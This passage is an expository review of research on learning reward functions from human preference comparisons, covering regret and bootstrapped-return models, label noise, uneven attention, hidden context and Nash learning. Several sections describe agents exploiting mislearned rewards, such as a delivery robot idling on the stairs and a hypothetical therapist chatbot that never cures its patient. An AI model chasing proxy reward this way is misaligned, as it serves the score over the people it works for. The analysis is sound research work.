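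In the formulas below, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected total after taking action a there. An asterisk means the agent acts perfectly from then on, and π means it acts as the evaluator imagines it will. The sums run over the steps in the clip.

| Model | Score | Cliff clip | Town clip | Preferred clip |
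|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s, a) | −3 | −3 | neither |
| Regret | Σ [Q*(s, a) − V*(s)] | 0 | −2 | cliff |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s, a) + V(final state) | −10 | −8 | town |
| Belief-based, evaluator trusts the car | Σ [Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)] | 0 | −2 | cliff |
| Belief-based, evaluator doubts the car | Σ [Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)] | −16 | −2 | town |

Under partial return, the evaluator has no preference, because both clips contain three minutes of driving.

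Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how far each action falls short of the best one available. The optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), measures this shortfall. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. A clip's regret is the sum of these advantages with the sign reversed. The cliff clip has zero regret because the car made no mistakes. In the town clip, the car spent three minutes getting one minute closer to home, which wasted two minutes.

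Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, define the bootstrapped return as the reward in the fragment plus V, the total that the chooser expects afterwards. V is her own estimate and needn't be accurate. If she expects both cars to drive well after the clips, she prefers the town clip, because that car's whole journey takes 8 minutes and the other's takes 10. Unlike regret, the bootstrapped return gives a car credit for starting close to home. If both clips had started in the same place, regret and the bootstrapped return would have agreed, as long as she was right about the rest of the journey and nothing was random.

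*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people judge an action by what they think this particular agent can do afterwards. An evaluator who imagines a perfect driver gives the same scores as under regret. If she instead thinks the car has an even chance of going over the cliff before it gets home, the rest of the cliff drive loses 27 points on average, 7 for the time and 20 for the risk. She thinks such a car would have done better on a safe 14-minute inland road, so the clip scores −3 − 27 + 14 = −16.

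The evidence that people look ahead is fairly good. When Knox and colleagues fitted the regret and partial-return models to human preferences, the regret model described the preferences better and led to better learned rewards. They also found that the change in a state's value over a fragment carries information about people's preferences that partial return does not. A later paper by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), gives an example of two fragments that both have a partial return of −2, but one has a regret of 4 and the other has less. Most readers would probably prefer the one with less regret. However, regret was compared mainly with partial return, so the evidence supports looking ahead in general more than it supports regret over the other two alternatives.

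Partial return also has a weakness. If all the clips have the same length, adding 2 points to every minute of driving changes no comparison between them, but it can change the best policy. If the car then gains points for every minute on the road, the best policy is never to go home. Skalse and colleagues' guarantee that comparisons determine the best policy is for whole trajectories and doesn't extend to clips.

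### What a learner infers from the wrong model

Marklund and Van Roy worked out what happens when a person chooses by one score and the learner assumes they use another. The table shows whether the learner, given unlimited data, is sure to end up with a reward that matches the person's goals. In the two rows for regret, the learner knows how the world really works.

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
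|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | yes | no | yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| By regret, with false beliefs | no | no | no |
| By bootstrapped return, whatever her beliefs | no | no | yes |

The bottom left cell matters most in practice, because it combines a person who looks ahead with the standard learner. Suppose action A earns 0 and action B earns 0.5. In the clips the person sees, A happens to lead to a state that she values at 1, and B to a state that she values at −1. The totals are 1 and −0.5, so she picks A about 82% of the time. If the data contain enough such pairs, the learner assigns A a higher reward than B, even if her expectations are correct.

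False beliefs cause a different error when people choose by regret. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot on a grid with treasure towards the right side. The person wrongly thinks that a robot leaving by the left edge will reappear on the right, so she prefers to see it go left. A learner that assumes she understands the grid can explain this only by a large reward for moving left at the edge. The robot then pushes against the wall. None of the three learners avoids this, because under regret her mistaken expectation affects the score of every step, and the learner can't distinguish that effect from a reward for the step.

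A learner can also go wrong by assuming that people look ahead when they don't. For example, staying in a good state might give a reward slightly below zero, while leaving gives zero but leads to a state where every step gives −1. Someone who judges single steps by partial return slightly prefers leaving. A learner that assumes the person judges by regret infers that leaving is the best action once all its consequences are counted, so the agent leaves.

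### Means mistaken for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a reward that mixes what people want with what they expect to lead to it can lead to the worst possible policy. Engineers sometimes create this mixture on purpose by rewarding progress, since an agent learns faster if it doesn't have to wait for the final result.

The example has three states, which could describe a delivery robot. The robot waits an average of 100 minutes for a parcel, without gaining or losing points. It then carries the parcel upstairs, which takes a minute and loses it 1 point. Handing the parcel over takes another minute and earns 100 points, and the robot goes back to waiting. If it does its job, it averages 99 points every 102 minutes, or 0.97 a minute. The worst it can do is stand on the stairs with the parcel forever, which averages −1 point a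 minute.

People like to see a parcel on its way up, so suppose the learned reward gives 5 points for each minute on the stairs instead of −1. A robot that keeps delivering averages 105 learned points every 102 minutes, or about 1.03 a minute. A robot that stays on the stairs gets 5 a minute, so it will learn to stay there. Any learned reward above 0.99 points a minute for the stairs has this effect, even though the hand-over still earns 100.

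Marklund and colleagues prove a general result for this three-state example. They assume the learned reward is a weighted mixture of the true reward and the value of each state, where value includes everything expected to follow. Any positive weight on value, however small, leads to the worst policy if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. By the conditions in their proof, a weight of 10% does so if the hand-over is worth more than 900 points and the average wait is more than 30 minutes.

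The standard method can even learn value in place of reward. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and choose by bootstrapped return. The reward of the shared starting state cancels, so their choice depends only on the value of the next state. A learner that assumes partial return treats that value as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons linking all the states, this learner recovers the value function up to a constant. In the delivery example, the robot then stays on the stairs even if the hand-over is worth only slightly more than 1 point. The people in this theorem make no mistakes about the future, so better-informed choosers wouldn't help.

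The optimal advantage is safer to mistake for reward. Standing on the stairs has a negative advantage because it delays the hand-over, so the robot does not keep earning reward for being close to success. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* found that using the exact optimal advantage as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But as Marklund and colleagues note, the paper also found that agents trained on a learned approximation of the advantage did poorly in a set of tasks that end. One plausible reason is that perfect behaviour earns an advantage of exactly 0, so a small positive error somewhere on a loop is enough to make circling forever look better than finishing.

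It is unclear how often this happens outside small examples. Marklund and colleagues think it likely wherever a very good state is hard to revisit, while a promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. They point to a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent learned the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. The agent had to pass a ladder to collect a key, but it stayed at the top rung. They also imagine a chatbot therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from the transcripts of human therapists, who ask a patient to resist washing his hands for a minute, then for longer. If the learned reward values the one-minute success for its own sake, the chatbot earns the most reward by repeating that exercise and never curing him, because a cured patient stops coming. Marklund and colleagues accept that their exact definition of a mixture is probably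 too strict for real learned rewards.

### Separating goals from beliefs

The last column of the table above suggests that we can solve this by learning the reward and the person's expectations together and then discarding the expectations. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works for any beliefs that meet three conditions.

1. Her preferences between complete, never-ending futures fit some reward function.
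2. She prefers one fragment to another exactly when she prefers the future that she imagines following it, and she imagines the same agent in the same world each time.
3. In the future she imagines, the share of time spent in each state over the long run doesn't depend on where the fragment ended.

Under these conditions, some reward r and value function V together explain all her preferences between fragments. For any such r and V, r alone gives her true preferences between futures.

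We can see why by subtracting the average reward per step in the future she imagines from the reward of every step. By the third condition, that average is the same wherever a fragment ends, so the remaining rewards add up to a finite total, which is a sum over the fragment plus a value for its final state. Her beliefs can change the final value in almost any way, but they change the rewards only by the same constant at every step. Subtracting a constant from every step of a never-ending future doesn't change any preference between futures. In the treasure example, the learner therefore attributes her liking for the left edge to a high V there rather than to a reward for walking into the wall.

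This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone can't reveal values, because Marklund and Van Roy assume that people pick the fragment they prefer more than half the time. That rules out someone who reliably chooses what she dislikes. Fragments also provide more information than the actions used in research on inferring false beliefs, because they show some outcomes as well. But the chooser must see those outcomes, so Marklund and Van Roy's theorem doesn't cover people who see only part of what happened. The third condition excludes someone who thinks that one fragment leads to permanent ruin and the other doesn't. Adding fictitious states to the model extends the theorem to some people who break the conditions, such as those who ignore the future altogether.

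Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One understood the walls, but the other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she valued every corner highly. They made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Learning was slower when expected future reward made up more of the score, and faster when both fragments ended on the same square, because the expectations then cancelled out.

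Chatbot training can't easily use that shortcut. The state of a conversation includes its text, so two different replies never lead to the same state. If people compare only single replies to the same prompt, a learner can infer the sum of each reply's reward and the value of its expected consequences, but not how much comes from each. To separate the two, the learner would also need people to judge fragments that begin partway through a conversation, without counting the earlier replies.

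### Beliefs about the agent's ability

If a learner can't remove people's expectations from its data, it matters whether people have the right ones. Dandekar and colleagues show that evaluators can do harm by assuming perfect behaviour after the fragment, even though perfect behaviour is the aim.

In their example, an agent chooses between a safe action that scores nothing and a risky one that leads to a further decision, where it either wins or loses. Suppose a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. A perfect agent would always win, so an evaluator who expects perfection is right to prefer the risky action for it. An agent that loses with probability p scores 1 − 2p on average, which is negative when p is above one half. If it loses 60% of the time, it averages −0.2, and the evaluator's preference has taught it to choose the worse action. An evaluator who is too pessimistic makes the opposite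 mistake. If she steers an agent that would win 80% of the time towards the safe action, it misses an average gain of 0.6.

Dandekar and colleagues therefore define the ideal belief as the one that would lead evaluators to label a given set of pairs so that the trained agent does as well as possible. With unlimited, error-free labels and an agent capable of any policy, evaluators should assume the agent will act perfectly. A real agent may have too little data or clumsy hardware, so evaluators may do better to judge by the best policy it can reach.

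They also put a limit on the damage. Let δ be the gap between the evaluator's estimate of Q and the ideal one for a single action in a single state, and let γ be the discount factor, which makes each later step count for less. The trained agent's expected return is then at most δ/(1 − γ) below the best achievable. This limit corresponds to an agent that faces the same bad decision at every step and loses δ each time, since δ + γδ + γ²δ + … adds up to δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 2, the limit is 20 points for γ = 0.9 and 200 for γ = 0.99. These limits are too loose to be informative about an agent that makes the risky choice once.

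The assumptions are also restrictive. Evaluators compare single steps and never make random errors. The agent stores a separate decision for each state, so a mistake in one state doesn't spread to similar ones. Training produces a policy that obeys every label. A chatbot meets none of these conditions, except perhaps the comparison of single steps. (If there are several gaps, the largest takes the place of δ.)

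Dandekar and colleagues simulated a less restricted case on a seven-by-seven grid, with two cliff squares directly between the start and the goal. The agent made random moves at a fixed rate, and simulated evaluators labelled its paths according to the rate they believed was true. When half the moves were random, evaluators who knew this produced an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 for those who assumed perfect control. Unjustified pessimism lowered returns more. For an agent with no random moves, the return was 7.92 with accurate evaluators and between 1.71 and 3.49 with those who expected errors. When 10% of moves were random, evaluators who assumed perfect control did better than accurate ones (3.11 against 1.47). The results therefore only roughly support the idea that accurate beliefs are best, and on this grid too much trust did less harm than too little.

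An online experiment tested whether real people's beliefs affect their comparisons by randomly assigning 259 participants to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car saved time in a way that left little room for error, for example by overtaking, while the other drove more cautiously.

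After attention checks, 146 people remained, and Dandekar and colleagues dropped eight at random to get three groups of 46. They averaged each person's answers, counting only those given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the good drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, the person who had seen the crash was the more cautious in about 65% of pairs made up of one person from each of these two groups. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

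The study is good evidence that a short video can change which kind of legal driving people prefer. It is weaker evidence for the belief-based formula, because seeing a crash may make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car, and because the analysis kept only answers given with extreme confidence. But GPT-4 rated participants' comments about the car's abilities as less favourable if they had seen the crash, so their beliefs about the car probably changed as well.

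### Regret in language-model training

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, applied regret to chatbot training. They argue that people judge a half-finished solution by how it seems likely to turn out and by what the writer could have done instead. Their method, RePO, takes the log-ratio that DPO uses as its reward and subtracts a penalty for how far the model that wrote the text tends to depart in later steps from the policy being trained. A promising step by a model that usually goes wrong later therefore scores lower than the same step by a model that finishes well.

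RePO did much better than DPO on most tests. With a 4-billion-parameter model, RePO's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 55.1%, compared with 32.9% for DPO. KTO beat RePO on several other measures, including the Arena-Hard benchmark (63.9% compared with 60.1%).

We can learn very little about human choosers from these results, because no person labelled the training pairs. GPT-5-mini scored the general replies, and an automatic check of the final answer determined which mathematics solution was better. That check doesn't depend on expectations about what comes next or on a comparison with what might have been. RePO still beat DPO on most of the mathematics tests, so its advantage there, at least, can't come from a more accurate model of how people choose.

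Kim and colleagues also cut the endings off correct solutions and added pairs in which the complete version was labelled as better. The extra pairs raised the smaller DPO model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5.2 points, but barely changed RePO's. Kim and colleagues think this suggests that RePO already incorporates a human tendency to mark down unfinished work, but they imposed the preference for complete solutions themselves. A direct test would be to show people the same half-finished solutions and vary what they believe about the model that will finish them.

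## What do inconsistent choices reveal?

Evaluators often disagree with each other about which of two answers is better, and quite often with their own earlier choices. A learner that fits the Bradley–Terry model treats all of this inconsistency as random error around one score. Some of it is random, but people also choose inconsistently because they examine some pairs more carefully than others, because something missing from the data affected the choice, or because no single score describes what they want. These causes distort the fitted reward in different ways, and the choices alone are not enough to tell them apart.

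### How often people agree

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed on a pair 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement on 300 prompts, where people could also declare a tie. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the 50 participants matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, only 56.1% of the time.

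A model trained on experts' choices can agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each expert independently picks the better report 83% of the time. Two experts will then agree on about 72% of pairs, but a model that always picks the better report will agree with each expert on 83%. The research-report study is therefore too pessimistic in treating the 71.4% agreement between its experts as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on their choices.

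People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot replies and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% if they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but we would expect 68% from people who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

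Ghafouri and colleagues found more extreme inconsistencies. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the minimum to a reworded version of much the same request. When two prompts meant the same but were worded differently, people's ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so a company couldn't easily screen out inconsistent people in advance.

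Average preferences can be stable even when individual choices are inconsistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot replies, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones, where 1 is perfect. But a stable average can still be wrong, because both halves will contain any mistake that everyone tends to make.

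### Random slips

The simplest kind of inconsistency is an evaluator who means to pick A and clicks on B. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for such slips by changing the loss used in direct preference optimisation. They assume that each recorded choice is the reverse of the true one with the same probability ε, which is below one half. If L is the ordinary loss, the corrected loss is

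[(1 − ε) × L(recorded choice) − ε × L(opposite choice)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the chatbot's implicit score is 2 points higher for the preferred answer, so the ordinary loss is 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a reversed one. With ε = 10%, the corrected losses are −0.12 and 2.38. Nine correct labels and one reversed label then average 0.13, the same as ten correct labels under the ordinary loss. The correction cancels the effect of reversed labels on average, whatever the scores are.

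The correction needs more data when more of the labels are wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the trained policy's shortfall is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of wrong labels, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. To keep the same guarantee as with no wrong labels, a company needs about 1.6 times as many labels if 10% are wrong and 25 times as many if 40% are. In their experiments on film reviews and HH-RLHF, the corrected loss did better than the ordinary one when they added noise to the labels.

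Correcting for a fixed error rate ε works much less well if the errors are systematic. Suppose evaluators make no mistakes on 90% of pairs, but on the rest a subtle flaw leads 70% of them to prefer the worse answer. The overall error rate is 7%, so an engineer sets ε to 7%. On the pairs with the flaw, the correction turns a 70% majority for the worse answer into (0.70 − 0.07)/(1 − 0.14), or 73%. Because the correction assumes that errors are a minority on every pair, it always moves a majority further from 50%, so it makes a wrong majority look stronger and can't reverse it. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, has the same limitation.

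Errors probably cluster on close pairs, since people were less likely to repeat a slight preference than a strong one. *Aligning to Illusions* shows that errors on close pairs also do more damage. Its author trained reward models after swapping the labels on 30% of the pairs. The smaller of two reward models reversed 23% of its preferences when the swapped pairs were those with the clearest difference in score, and 40% when they were the closest pairs. That is nearly as many as the 44% it reversed when half of all labels were swapped at random, which left no information in the data.

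### Uneven attention

An evaluator comparing two computer programs can see at a glance that one crashes, but it may take her an hour to find a security hole. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models choices by people who spend their effort unevenly like this. For each pair,

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (value of A − value of B)

The values are the ones the person would assign after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β replaces the sensitivity in the Bradley–Terry formula, but it can differ between pairs. The default η is whatever pushes her towards one answer regardless of its value, such as its position on the screen.

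The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. If each unit of information takes effort κ to gather, the best strategy gives log-odds of this form with β = 1/κ, so people are less attentive where the facts are harder to find. Xing derives this for a person's choices in a given state of the evidence and proposes it as an approximation for the overall choice rates a learner sees.

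A comparison can be hard because the answers are close or because the difference between them is hidden. Suppose two poems differ in value by 0.2 and people read both with full attention (β = 1). The log-odds are 0.2, and 55% choose the better poem. Now suppose two programs differ by 4 points because one has a security hole, but hardly anyone looks for it (β = 0.05). The log-odds are again 0.2, so 55% choose the better program. A standard reward model gives both pairs a difference of 0.2, which is correct for the poems but 20 times too small for the programs.

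Defaults can come from almost anything that people notice easily. *Aligning to Illusions* describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned its position as a reason.

Length is the best-documented surface feature in reward learning. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models to predict the choices in the HH-RLHF dataset. They then added four simple measurements of each reply: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how similar it was to the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, performance rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Each feature had a weak effect on its own, and most of their influence came from combinations. This improvement doesn't show that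 people are wrong to care about these features, since an answer may be longer because it explains more.

Some of the reliance on length may come from the reward models themselves. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when the labels were pure noise. Xing adds confidence to the list of features that are easy to check. An assertive answer plausibly gets more votes than a hesitant one of equal quality, but the evidence Xing cites comes from reward models and is mainly about length.

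### How correct majorities produce a wrong ranking

Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of choice rates only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, because each log-odds is a difference in scores and (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0. Xing uses this as a test. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the data pass, and the scores are the true values times β. If attention varies, the data usually fail. Data can also pass when the scores don't match the true values, for example when an evaluator gives every long answer an extra point.

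Engineers fit the scores whether or not the data pass, and the result can be badly wrong. Suppose there are three sets of instructions for assembling a bookcase. A is worth 2 points, B is worth 1, and C, which leaves out a step, is worth 0. B and C have the same layout, so people easily notice the missing step when they see the two together. A has a different layout, which makes it tiring to compare with either of the others.

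| Comparison | True difference | Attention (β) | Log-odds | Share choosing the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

In each comparison, most people choose correctly. But the log-odds around the cycle are 0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A. They add up to 2.0 instead of zero. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, and a chatbot trained on it would learn to write instructions like B.

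This happens because the fitted scores rank the items by their average share of wins. A wins 60% of the time against both B and C, so it averages 60%. B wins 40% of the time against A and 88% against C, so it averages 64%. B ranks above A because it is easy to compare with C, which is a bad alternative.

More data of the same kind won't fix this. Xing proves that, for any set of values, some combination of defaults explains the observed choice rates exactly. If we assume there are no defaults, we can at least trust each majority, which gives the right order in this example. But we still can't tell how much better one item is than another, because a different level of attention for each pair can explain a gap of any size.

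### The cost of inattention

Low attention makes labels much less informative, even if the learner knows β and there are no defaults. Xing shows that if A and B differ by δ, the learner needs on the order of 1/(β²δ²) labels just to work out which is better, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels. For a gap of 1 point and an error rate of at most 5%, it needs at least 4 labels if β = 1 and at least 325 if β = 0.1. If β = 0, no number of labels is enough. With an unknown default in favour of the worse answer, extra labels can make the learner more confident of the wrong ranking.

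This is a problem for methods that save money by asking people about the pairs they are most evenly divided on. In the standard model, one more label is most informative about the difference in value when people are split nearly evenly. But if the split is even because nobody noticed the difference, another label from an equally inattentive person adds almost no information.

### Evidence from votes and eye movements

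Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two chatbots. The data cover 57,477 comparisons among 64 models, including older ones such as Claude 2.1 and early versions of GPT-4. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models.

Cycles that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. In simulations where a single score per model determined the votes, chance alone produced an average of 2.5% and rarely as much as 4.2% (p = 0.008). So the votes probably did not come from one score per model, but the misfit was small. The best-fitting scores lost 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and perhaps only 0.0013 after allowing for noise. For comparison, the result of a fair coin flip is 1 bit. The evidence of a misfit was also weaker when ties counted as half a win for each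 side (p = 0.06).

Uneven attention could explain the cycles, but pooling votes from many people who asked many different questions can also produce them. Xing accepts that the result is consistent with the attention model but that other explanations also fit.

A laboratory study by Tavares and colleagues, which Xing reanalysed, provides more direct evidence about attention. In 31,854 trials, 25 people decided which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference, and recorded how long each person took and where they looked. The effective β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people, so with a gap of one step, the least sensitive person would choose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%.

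A single choice contained 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time contained 0.035 bits about the size of this gap. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as the increase for a full step of actual difference in closeness (1.14). Looking longer at a bar may lead people to choose it, but they may also look longer at a bar they are about to choose.

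Xing suggests that companies record response times to tell close pairs from pairs with hidden differences. This may help when people sense a problem and hesitate, but it is less likely to help when nobody notices the flaw. An evaluator who misses the security hole may choose as quickly as if there were none. Also, how long people take to judge angles is weak evidence of how long they take to compare two essays.

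### Hidden context

Even perfectly attentive people will seem inconsistent if the data leave out something that affected their choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such a missing factor hidden context. It could be who made the choice, which instructions they had, or their mood.

One example is a chatbot that gives advice about applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

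In a similar case, suppose 60% of users are well off and 40% are not, and the chatbot can offer essay tips, information about grants or information about loans.

| | Value to well-off users (60%) | Value to low-income users (40%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Grants | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Loans | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |

If the company compares only essay tips and grants, 60% of choices favor essay tips, so the reward model ranks tips above grants. Grants are worth almost four times as much on average, but the comparisons don't show how strongly anyone prefers one to the other.

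Now suppose the company compares each pair of the three options equally often. Essay tips win 60% of the time against grants and 60% against loans, an average of 60%. Grants win 40% of the time against essay tips and always win against loans, because both groups prefer grants to loans. Grants therefore average 70% and now come first. Adding loans has reversed the ranking of essay tips and grants, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

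Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that whenever all pairs come up equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their average probability of winning. Voting theorists call this the Borda count, after a rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below them. The Borda count also produces the wrong ranking of the bookcase instructions.

One well-known weakness of Borda count as a voting rule is that people can gain by lying. If the well-off users claim to prefer loans to grants, grants will win only 40% of the time against each alternative, and essay tips will come first again. Hired evaluators may have little reason to lie, but users who want a chatbot to share their politics might have a reason to.

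Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the method still normally ranks options by their average value when hidden context only adds random variation with the same distribution to every option. But they also prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons, because people who choose without error reveal only the order of their preferences, not their strength. Ignoring strength can be an advantage, though, since it stops a few people with extreme views from outweighing everyone else.

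### Learning a distribution instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The probability that a person chooses A over B is then Φ((μA − μB)/√(σA² + σB²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other, the model spreads its probability over a fixed list of scores. If people disagree about an answer for reasons missing from the data, its distribution should be wide, however much data there is.

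They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some evaluators chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. When one reward model learns from both sets of choices, the criterion behind each choice is hidden context. To measure its effect, they calculated the share of all variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer's distribution. For the version with means and standard deviations, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data but only 0.53 for the two together, indicating that the combined data lacked relevant context.

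They also used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A risk-averse reward model scores each answer at the 1st percentile of its distribution. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one, and how often its scores matched people's judgments of which reply to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model trained on both datasets | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed about helpfulness |
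|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution alone increased the preference for harmful replies, and only risk aversion reduced it. These 2023 results are for reward models, which Siththaranjan and colleagues did not use to train a chatbot.

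The method has other limits. A wide distribution shows that something is missing but doesn't identify what, and careless evaluators may widen the distribution as much as a real conflict of values does. The model also draws the scores of A and B independently, although a real person judges both with the same tastes. Using risk aversion is also a decision about whose preferences count, because it favours an answer that nobody minds over one that most people love and a few hate.

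### Types of evaluator

A company might prefer to find out which groups its evaluators belong to and learn a separate reward for each group. Raheja and Pochhi describe a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify these groups and rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

Suppose half the evaluators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50–50, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common or if everyone flipped a coin. B is a natural compromise only in the first population, where everyone ranks it second. Asking each person to rank all three answers would distinguish this population from the others, because B would always be in the middle.

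The example assumes that each person judges one pair and that the data are anonymous. A company can learn more if it records who made each choice and asks the same person about several pairs. It still has to assume that a person's answers about different pairs express the same preferences, which is harder to justify when people often reverse their choices within three days.

### When no single score fits

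Some people's preferences are circular even when they pay attention. A student may prefer a thorough explanation to a clear one because it covers more, and the clear one to a short one because it is easier to follow, but prefer the short one to the thorough one because the thorough one is much longer. Raheja and Pochhi suggest that such cycles arise because different qualities dominate different comparisons. A group can also have circular preferences when none of its members do. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

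In this case, Bradley–Terry training gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Nash learning from human feedback, developed by Munos and colleagues, does not use scores. As Raheja and Pochhi describe it, the method treats training as a game between two policies, which a policy wins by giving the answer people prefer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. For the circular group, this policy gives each answer a third of the time, as a good rock-paper-scissors player does with the three moves.

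It's less clear that Nash learning helps when the cycles come from inattention. It does give the right answer for the bookcase instructions. A wins 60% of the time against each alternative, so the equilibrium is to give A every time. Nash learning uses only which option wins each comparison and by how much, so it doesn't reward B for its easy wins over C.

The result changes if there is also a default. Suppose C is longer than A, and its length adds 0.8 to the log-odds of choosing C when people compare the two. The log-odds of A over C fall from 0.4 to −0.4, so 60% of people now choose C. The majority preferences now form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives A about 66% of the time and B and C about 17% each. That is still better than Bradley–Terry training, which ranks B first, but about one answer in six is now C, the set of instructions with the missing step. This happens because Nash learning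 treats the oversight as a real preference and gives it some weight. If A and C were the only options, it would give C every time.

Xing describes the two lines of research as complementary. Nash learning addresses how to handle circular preferences, while the attention model explains how choices can be circular even when no one's preferences are. A company would need to know whether the preferences behind its data are circular before choosing a method, and it can't tell from the choices alone.

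### Choices under uncertainty

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that a learner can infer more about people's values when they choose without knowing the right answer.

The main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If the tests were always conclusive, every doctor would treat only the patients who were having one, and an observer would learn nothing about how each doctor weighs a missed heart attack against an unnecessary treatment. But suppose the tests give only probabilities, and a doctor treats patients with a 12% chance of a heart attack but not those with an 8% chance. Her threshold is then around 10%, which means she considers a missed heart attack about nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

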